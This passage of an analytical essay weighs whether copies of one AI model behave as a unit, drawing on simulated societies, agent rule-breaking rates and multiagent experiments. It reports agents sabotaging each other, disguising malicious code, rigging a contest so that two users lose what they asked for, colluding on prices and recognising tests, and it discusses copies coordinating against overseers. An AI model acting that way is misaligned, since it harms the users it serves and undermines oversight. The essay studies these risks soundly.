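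This reluctance depended partly on how the law was presented. Rehm replayed votes on one removal law and changed when it took effect. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim at once, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later crisis. Agents also put themselves first. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bills 85% of the time when they removed another agent and 3% of the time when they removed the author. It evidently didn't treat another copy's survival as equivalent to its own, even though both ran on the same weights.

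Groups in the smallest lake lasted longer when agents used extended reasoning before decisions, and also when the group started with a treasury of 100 units. With extended reasoning, nobody starved in 11 of 40 runs, but the group had removed members in all 11. With the treasury, nobody starved in 11 runs either, but all five agents stayed in ten of them, and proposals to exile someone almost disappeared. Scarcity therefore pushed agents toward harming each other, and more reasoning made them more willing to do so.

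Unequal power can have a similar effect even without a shortage at the start. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents on one model shared a pool of $120. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to a maximum of $120. In one version, all four agents were equals. In another, a "king" saw what the other three had taken and could then take any amount of what was left. In a third, a "boss" also moved last but could take no more than $30. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted twelve rounds.

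| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

This game gave agents points for what they left in the pool, so the high scores for equals don't prove that models have learned to share since GovSim. Taking $3 earned an agent 1 point but lowered the scores of all four agents, including the taker, by 0.75 points each, so the taker gained only 0.25. In GovSim, fish left in the lake were worth nothing to the agents until somebody caught them.

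Many kings took too much, and ignorance is a weaker explanation here because, in separate tests, all six models recognized in at least 92% of questions that taking less would earn more over several rounds. The prompts gave the kings no cruel personality, and their subjects ran on the same weights, so the difference came from the position they held. Position alone isn't decisive, though, since GPT-4o's kings left enough for the others in every run.

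The means of harm and the model thus have to be considered together. In *Emergence World*, agents on one model behaved differently in a mixed town than in a town of their own, so a model whose agents are peaceful among themselves may not be peaceful alongside agents on other models.

### Conflict that the measures miss

Some of the calm could also come from what researchers counted. A count of crimes alone would have missed that agents in the Claude town falsely pleaded poverty. In GovSim, an agent that had caught more than its share usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger quota, so agents could appear more cooperative in a transcript of the discussion than they were when fishing.

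However, hidden conflict was most likely to be found in the Claude town, and little was found. The audit of the town's logs may have missed some lies, but it would have had to miss a great deal for the Claude town to have had as much conflict as the Gemini town.

Hardly any other studies have looked for conflict. Masumori and colleagues measured how distinct the OpenLife agents became and who addressed whom, but neither measure would show whether two agents were in conflict. In the fifty-agent world, an agent that stopped answering may have been avoiding someone or may have had nothing more to write, and contact counts can't distinguish the two. Alisch and colleagues could search the saved memories for grievances that agents recorded but never expressed.

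## Whether the differences reach values and serious choices

The amount of fighting in a group is a poor measure of whether its members have different values, because agents with the same values can quarrel over a single credit, while those with different values can get along for weeks if nothing tests them. Agents built on one model may differ in job and manner and still make the same serious decisions, such as whether to steal, lie for money or disobey an order. The available data suggest that the model affects such decisions more than the assigned role does, and that an agent's history and the other agents around it matter too. But this evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have given long-lived agents on one model the same serious choice and compared what they did.

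### What personality tests leave open

A questionnaire can't show whether the differences reach values and serious choices, because models' answers are a poor guide to their conduct. *The Personality Illusion* compared the self-reported traits of twelve models with their behaviour in tasks on risk, bias, honesty and yielding to others. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that human studies predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

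Personas had a similarly uneven effect. An agreeable persona made models describe themselves as much more agreeable. But when the researchers told the models that the user disagreed with their answers to moral dilemmas, the persona had no detectable effect on how often they gave in.

General statements can also be compatible with very different decisions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* gives the example of a model whose questionnaire answers indicate that it tends to recommend putting the other person's perspective first, but which advises against it when that person's opinion is harmful. The model may be making a sensible exception, but the questionnaire doesn't show when it would make one.

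A single decision isn't enough either. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their behavioural tasks in separate conversations with matched settings. Models showed almost the same level of stereotyping each time and were partly consistent in honesty, but how far they yielded to social pressure in one conversation didn't carry over to the next. Earlier questions in the same conversation also affected the results, because models tended to adopt a policy they had only been asked to evaluate.

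### A costly dilemma for saved copies

A better test would use saved copies of agents, like those Alisch and colleagues used for their personality tests. Researchers could then give each agent the same dilemma, one that requires a sacrifice, at several points in a run.

Suppose a neighbour pays an agent's copy five credits by mistake. The neighbour will run out of energy without them, and the copy needs them for its own next recharge. The copy can return the credits or keep them, and the harness records its choice. Every agent's copy faces this dilemma 20 times, each time from the same saved state.

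Even if all the agents had the same probability p of returning the credits, the share of repeats in which they did so would vary by chance. With n repeats, the variance of these shares would be:

p(1 − p) / n

If p is 0.5 and n is 20, the variance is 0.0125, a standard deviation of 0.11. An agent that returns the credits in 45% of repeats may therefore not differ at all from one that returns them in 60%. But if the standard deviation across the agents were 0.30, the variance would be 0.09, about seven times the variance expected from chance, and the agents would really differ in how they handle this choice.

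Testing copies of the agents from several points in the run would help find the cause. At the start, the agents have empty memories, so any difference beyond chance comes from their personas or other seeded differences. If the agents differ more by hour 60, something that accumulated during the run must have caused it. Researchers would also need to run some agents alone, to separate the effects of company from those of accumulated text. They would need several worlds to check that the result wasn't particular to one run.

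The choice of dilemma also matters. If every copy always returns the credits, the result is evidence of a common value, but it doesn't show whether the agents would differ in a harder case. Wording can also change decisions, as it did when Rehm's agents voted on removing a member, so each dilemma should be worded in several ways. The score should depend on what the copy does with the credits, not on another model's opinion of its answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* warns that model judges can agree with a model's description of itself when human judges don't.

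### Ten rule-breaking rates from one town

The closest available data come from the mixed town in *Emergence World*, where ten agents with different roles ran on four models. For each agent, Emergence AI published the number of violations and the share of actions that were violations. Dividing the number by the share gives the approximate action counts below.

| Agent | Role | Model | Violations | Actions | Rate |
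|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | about 1,460 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | about 3,290 | 3.1% |
| Horizon | Explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | about 200 | 2.0% |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | about 640 | 1.4% |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | about 500 | 0.6% |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | about 500 | 0.2% |
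| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | about 800 | 0.1% |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 4,122 | 0.07% |
| Genome | Scientist | Grok | 0 | about 1,100 | 0% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 4,046 | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations. Both ran on Gemini, as did Anchor, whose violation rate was 13 times lower than Flora's. This is the best sign in the data that agents on one model can differ widely in serious conduct. Anchor's role doesn't explain its restraint, since its role description was the one that recommended physical confrontations.

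The gap between Flora and Mira is less impressive. They committed similar numbers of violations, and Mira's rate is lower mainly because it took more than twice as many other actions. If Flora set 56 fires, as Emergence AI reports elsewhere, rather than the 28 counted here, its rate would be about 9.7%. The two were also a couple and set fires together, so their records aren't independent.

Chance is unlikely to explain Anchor's low rate. At Mira's rate, about 15 of Anchor's 500 actions would have been violations, but only three were. However, the agents may not have been active at the same time. Seven of the ten died during the run, and Emergence AI doesn't report when each one did. Flora was still setting fires on day 12, so it took at most about 120 actions a day. At that pace, Anchor's 500 actions would have taken only about four days. Flora set three fires on day 4 and twelve on day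 12, so Anchor may have died before the worst of the violence. A fair comparison would cover only the days when all three agents were alive.

### One role on two models

Emergence AI published individual rates for single-model towns for only one agent, Kade, the risk researcher. Running on Claude, Kade broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions in the mixed town and in none of its 1,826 actions in the Claude town. Running on Grok in the Grok town, it broke them in 3.6% of its actions, roughly fifty times its rate on Claude in the mixed town. Kade's role was the same throughout, so the model seems to matter far more than the role.

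Part of the gap probably comes from the company Kade kept. Grok agents as a group broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.44% in the mixed town. If Kade on Grok had improved by the same factor, its rate in the mixed town would have been:

3.6% × 0.44 / 4.6 ≈ 0.34%

That is still about five times the rate of Kade on Claude, down from fifty times. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a change of town would affect Kade as much as it affected the average Grok agent.

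The crime-free Claude town, which had all ten roles, is stronger evidence that the roles alone didn't cause the violence. Individual rates from the Gemini town would be just as useful. The model would explain most of the agents' conduct if all ten had been close to the average of 5.3%, but roles or histories would matter much more if two or three had committed most of the crimes. The online repository for *Emergence World* listed the full record of tool calls as still to come.

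### Changes in mixed company

The average rates for each model also differed between its own town and the mixed town.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town | Violations in mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

Emergence AI calls this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Only the change for Grok is large, and the roles differed between the two towns. The mixed town had three Grok agents, while the Grok town had ten, including the Flora and Anchor who fought on the first day. Another possibility is that the Grok agents in the mixed town were just as ready to hit back but had fewer neighbours who started fights with them.

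The increase for Claude comes from a single episode. On day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. This fits retaliation better than the explanation in the announcement of *Emergence World*, which suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. An agent that had adopted theft as a norm would probably also steal from bystanders, but Kade stole only from Flora.

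The Kade in the Claude town could have had the same dispositions as the Kade in the mixed town, even though it committed no violations. At the mixed-town rate, it would be expected to commit about 1.3 violations in its 1,826 actions, with roughly a one in four chance of committing none. The two Kades also didn't face the same provocation, because nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's home.

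Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, committed no violations. It placed 47 bricks in a monument to dead agents and published a statistical analysis of aggression in the town. Lovely's role was to preserve the community's history, while Kade's was to take risks that others avoided. These roles may have influenced how each agent responded to the violence, although Emergence AI doesn't report whether Flora ever attacked Lovely.

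### Stances that override an assigned identity

In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Song and Wang (2026) tested whether agents keep the opinions their prompts give them. They placed 30 GPT-4o agents in a simulated community that was about to get a waste incineration plant. Ten agents were environmental advocates, ten supported economic growth and ten were neutral. A human researcher joined as a new resident and argued for one side, using either rational or emotional appeals. They ran a separate simulation for each combination of side and appeal, and interviewed the agents at the end about their views and how much they trusted the newcomer.

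After rational arguments for the environment, nine of the ten neutral residents moved to the environmental side, and some supporters of growth wavered. In all, 12 of the 30 agents changed sides, compared with two after rational arguments for growth. Zhang and colleagues concluded that agents have stances of their own that can override their assigned identities. Liu later cited this as evidence of emergent individuality.

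The result points more towards common values. Agents with three different identities leaned the same way, as one would expect if the lean came from their shared model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lean to biases in the training data. An agent that abandons its assigned opinion for the model's usual one becomes less distinct from the others.

Emotional arguments for growth moved 20 of the 30 agents by at least one point on the opinion scale, although 19 reported low trust in the speaker. Eight environmental advocates moved slightly towards the economic position despite distrusting the speaker. The first version of the paper called such shifts hypocritical. A revised version describes them as partial concessions, because these agents accepted that the economy mattered but still put the environment first. No agent had to give anything up for its opinion in any of these conditions.

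Zhang and colleagues also observed ten agents in a simulated café for 75 steps. Mason, a staff member, and Jonas, a tourist, exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps and then exchanged 25, more than any other pair. The owner fell from first to fourth in overall contact. The owner lost only attention, since the simulation didn't test whether staff would disobey an order, but the first version of the paper describes the change as agents dismantling an assigned hierarchy. The change also followed a confrontation that the researchers introduced at step 51.

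### Common values or changed conduct

On one reading, agents built on the same model differ mostly in their jobs, friends and self-descriptions, and draw on the same values when a choice is serious. The Claude town, the shared environmental lean and the obedience of Altera's taxpayers in Minecraft all fit this reading well.

The other reading is that an agent's history can change its behavior in ways that matter. The differences among the three Gemini agents give this some support, subject to the reservations about their survival times. So do the memory experiments of Dabas and colleagues and of Kuroki and colleagues, in which memories changed how agents handled professional tasks and weighed losses. The transplants of the authoritarian agent's memory are less relevant because the tests that followed weren't designed around serious choices.

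Both readings can be partly right. A model may give all its agents the same tendency to retaliate when someone burns their home, while history determines whose home burns. The agents would share a value and still behave very differently. The dilemma test could separate these possibilities, because every copy would face the same situation. If Flora's copies and Anchor's copies made the same choices, their different behavior in the town would have come from their circumstances. If their choices differed, but those of copies made on the first day did not, their experiences would have changed how they decide.

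The second result would be more worrying for anyone who relies on tests done before an agent starts work. Alisch and colleagues warn that a safety constraint that holds at the start may become brittle once an agent has rewritten enough of its memory. They didn't test this directly, but their saved copies could be used to check whether an agent that refuses a harmful request in its first hour still refuses it in its sixty-fifth.

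## What simulated societies can show about deployed copies

In most of the eight cases, agents built on one model cooperated or at least left each other alone. This is only weak evidence that many deployed copies of an advanced AI would act as a unit. A few peaceful runs can't rule out that splits are fairly common, and deployed copies face conditions that most of the simulations left out. Copies can also get along without pursuing a common aim. When Anthropic gave conflicting orders to copies of the same model, the copies sabotaged each other's work, although copies of one of its strongest models nearly always agreed on a truce eventually.

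### Why copies might act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, makes an early version of the argument about emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Shulman imagines groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An operator could save an emulation in its most productive state, test the saved version for loyalty, and start any number of copies from it. Because the copies' values might change as their experiences diverge, in this scenario they agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by fresh copies from the same saved state. Shulman argues that such groups would outcompete emulations that refuse deletion, and that a government could staff its army and police with them.

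The deployed copies stay united because they start with the same values and never run long enough to change them. Most of the simulated agents kept their memories for the whole run, so those simulations don't test this. Carlini's compiler team was more like the deployed copies, because each of its sessions began without memories of earlier ones.

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* applies a similar idea to future companies. Copies of a single AI manager could replace thousands of middle managers and carry out one coherent plan. Human employees often pursue their own aims instead of the firm's. Patel expects this problem to disappear inside such a company but to get worse between the AI managers and the outside shareholders, who would know far less about the business. He is only 25% sure that the essay is roughly right.

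*The Artificial Self* gives four reasons why instances of one model might coordinate unusually well. They can exchange information faster than people, their preferences are more alike, they can all copy a strategy that worked for one of them, and they can use tools for overseeing AI on each other. According to *The Pando Problem*, a model that learns in training to divide large tasks among its own instances might also acquire the habit of acting as part of a larger agent, and might keep that habit even if a company later used the instances to check one another. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* says that models with a shared training history might have similar misaligned goals, which could make them more inclined to coordinate.

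### Why they might not

Robin Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, that minds with the same values can still coordinate badly, and that keeping their values the same is expensive. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have skills that can't be merged back into one mind. If an operator keeps replacing them with a single saved version, that version may do each job worse than a specialist would. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits more cheaply, but he concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a bit better because they share values.

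Language-model agents face a similar trade-off. Memory lets an agent learn its job, but it also helps make the agent different from other copies, as the swaps in the fifty-agent world showed.

Agents may not see other copies as part of themselves either. *AI identity is not tied to its model* reports that agents on Moltbook don't particularly identify with their weights. One of them, Pith, moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, and described this as waking up in a different body. These self-descriptions are weak evidence of how an agent will act. But *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model what to identify with, such as its weights or a single conversation, can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals does. If so, designers can partly decide how united copies are.

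A reader's comment on *The Artificial Self* objects that agents coordinate well mainly in groups designed for it, such as coding teams whose prompts all describe the same task. Even a shared task may not be enough, since Cursor's agents were working on the same product and still did poorly until the company assigned them roles. Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues more generally that collusion becomes harder as participants' roles, knowledge and situations become more diverse.

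### Similar behaviour, shared mistakes and joint action

Copies can behave alike without having agreed on anything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes thirty agents that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their separate lines of work. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

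When agents behave alike, they can all make the same bad choice, and the group does badly as a result. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Shared mistakes also make one copy a poor check on another, as Anthropic suspected of its shop manager and shopkeeper.

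Agents must coordinate on a common aim to act together deliberately. In a pricing game, Anthropic told three to eight sellers to maximize their own profits and gave them a private channel. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Each seller gained from the agreement, so they didn't need to care about each other to make it. When Anthropic removed direct communication, the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. This might be silent coordination or just similar reasoning, but buyers would pay more either way. Similarity helps copies coordinate when they all have to make the same choice, but hinders them when they need to make different ones.

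Agents can also work together on an aim a person has set. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical prompts and a shared forum, and had them search 15 software projects for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of search. A team running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. The experiment doesn't show that copies would adopt a common aim of their own, which is the main worry about copies acting as a unit.

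### Copies with conflicting orders

Most of the simulated agents had a common goal or none at all, whereas deployed copies act for different people, whose wishes can conflict. Anthropic tested such a conflict in a scenario inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three instances of the same Claude model had orders to rewrite a program on a shared machine, but in three different programming languages. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

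Instances of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement.

Peace among the copies didn't always serve their users. In many of the successful episodes, agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up on their users' instructions. One agent, told to use Rust, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The agents' deal would have left two of the three users without what they had asked for.

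Copies therefore probably look more united in simulations with a common goal than they would be when working for rivals. Opposed interests don't always lead to sabotage, since the agents in Anthropic's employee marketplace traded peacefully. But both sides can gain from a sale, while only one language could win on the shared machine.

### Other differences from deployment

Most simulations have low stakes, so copies look more united in them than they might under pressure. But low stakes also give the copies little to gain from acting together against the people in charge, so these simulations can't show whether copies would do so if they had more to gain.

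Agents in short runs have less time to diverge, so they look more alike than copies with months of separate memories. However, many deployed copies handle a single conversation and start the next one with no memory of it. These copies may be more alike than the residents of a town simulated for fifteen days, and closer to the copies in Shulman's scenario. The instances in Anthropic's conflict test also had no long histories, so the test doesn't show whether separate memories would have made them quicker to fight or to settle.

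Simulated copies may get different prompts from deployed ones, which can change how they behave. Altera prompted its agents to be pro-social, which would make copies look more cooperative than they would be without such instructions. Smallville's residents each had their own biography, whereas millions of deployed conversations may start from the same company prompt. The layout of a prompt can also matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, described a player as strategic and keen to maximize its payoff, using prose, a bullet list or a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but shifted another model's by only one point. Copies of a model that is sensitive to format could therefore behave very differently because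 their users format instructions differently.

Deployed copies will also meet agents built on other models. *Emergence World* argues that safety analysis should cover the whole deployed system, including the other agents and the environment. The Grok agents behaved better in the mixed town, which suggests that results from a single-model world may be misleading about how alike copies would be among agents built on other models.

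Most of the simulations used older or cheaper models, and copies of stronger models could be more united. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, so they could find the right answer only by sharing what they knew. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so even copies of Mythos 5 lost some information between them and fell well short of the flawless communication in Patel's essay.

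Greater ability doesn't always bring more cooperation. Anthropic's strongest models often locked the other agents out before making peace with them. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies populations that compete for scarce resources, although it mainly concerns AI from different developers.

Agents may also behave differently if they recognize a test. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version updated in September 2026, audited 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. Six leading models read the studies' instructions and correctly inferred what the study was about in 65.2% of cases, up from 50.8% in a smaller pilot with older models. At least half of the models identified the aim in about 90% of the studies of public goods and shared resources, but in only 12.5% of the studies of open-ended agent societies. Recognition is therefore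 a bigger concern for GovSim's lake than for a simulated town.

A model that can name a study's aim when asked may not notice it during a run. If it does notice, the effect would depend on the study. A model that recognizes a test of cooperation may cooperate more, which would make copies look more united than they are, while one that recognizes the Stanford prison experiment may act more hostile.

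### What ten peaceful runs can rule out

Even if a simulation matched deployment perfectly, a few runs would say little about rare events. If each run has a probability p of splitting into hostile groups, the chance that ten independent runs all stay intact is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest rate still compatible with ten intact runs, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

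p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten runs without a split thus leave open that about one in four would split. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives:

| Runs, none of which split | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single peaceful run, like the original Smallville, rules out almost nothing, however many agents it has. The ten fifty-agent worlds rule out more, but Alisch and colleagues weren't looking for hostile groups, so the 26% figure assumes they didn't miss any. The figure also applies only to that combination of model, personas and rules.

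Simulating 299 worlds of the same length would take nearly 21,000 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors. A 1% rate could still matter, since a company running 10,000 such groups would expect about 100 to split. The same calculation applies to secret cooperation against people, so ten runs without any would also leave open a rate as high as 26%.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, a much larger sample, so chance can't easily explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the older models. But all the episodes used the same dispute, so running more would make the result for that dispute more precise without showing how copies handle a different one.

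### Likeness to people and likeness to deployed agents

Researchers have criticized simulations with language models on broader grounds. Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, argues that language models make results harder to explain because it is hard to trace why a model gave a particular answer. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) objects that agents tend to act like an "average persona". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies measuring variety in behaviour find less among agents than among people, and that methods for validating these simulations are still at an early stage.

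Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. They name five problems, including a lack of diversity and a tendency to please the user, but consider them solvable. For now, they support cautious exploratory use, such as pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms.

Much of this criticism is about whether the agents behave like humans. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only studies that model human behaviour, and *The PIMMUR Principles* excludes work that only describes AI societies. In a study of how copies of a model behave, a lack of variety is a finding about the agents, even though it would be a flaw in a model of human society.

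This reply doesn't answer every objection, because a simulated agent still stands in for a deployed one that has different instructions, tools and users. The PIMMUR audit found that 50.6% of prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. If an agent cooperates because it was prompted to, its behaviour is little evidence of how copies without that prompt would act, even if no one compares it to a person. When the PIMMUR researchers repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

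Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should require stronger checks. A simulation used only to suggest a possibility needs modest checks, such as a second prompt or model. An explanation of why something happens needs more, and advice about real decisions needs the most. By this standard, the peaceful simulations can suggest that deployed copies might get along. A company that wanted to rely on this would have to vary the model, the prompts, the memories and the agents' goals, and check that the copies still cooperated.
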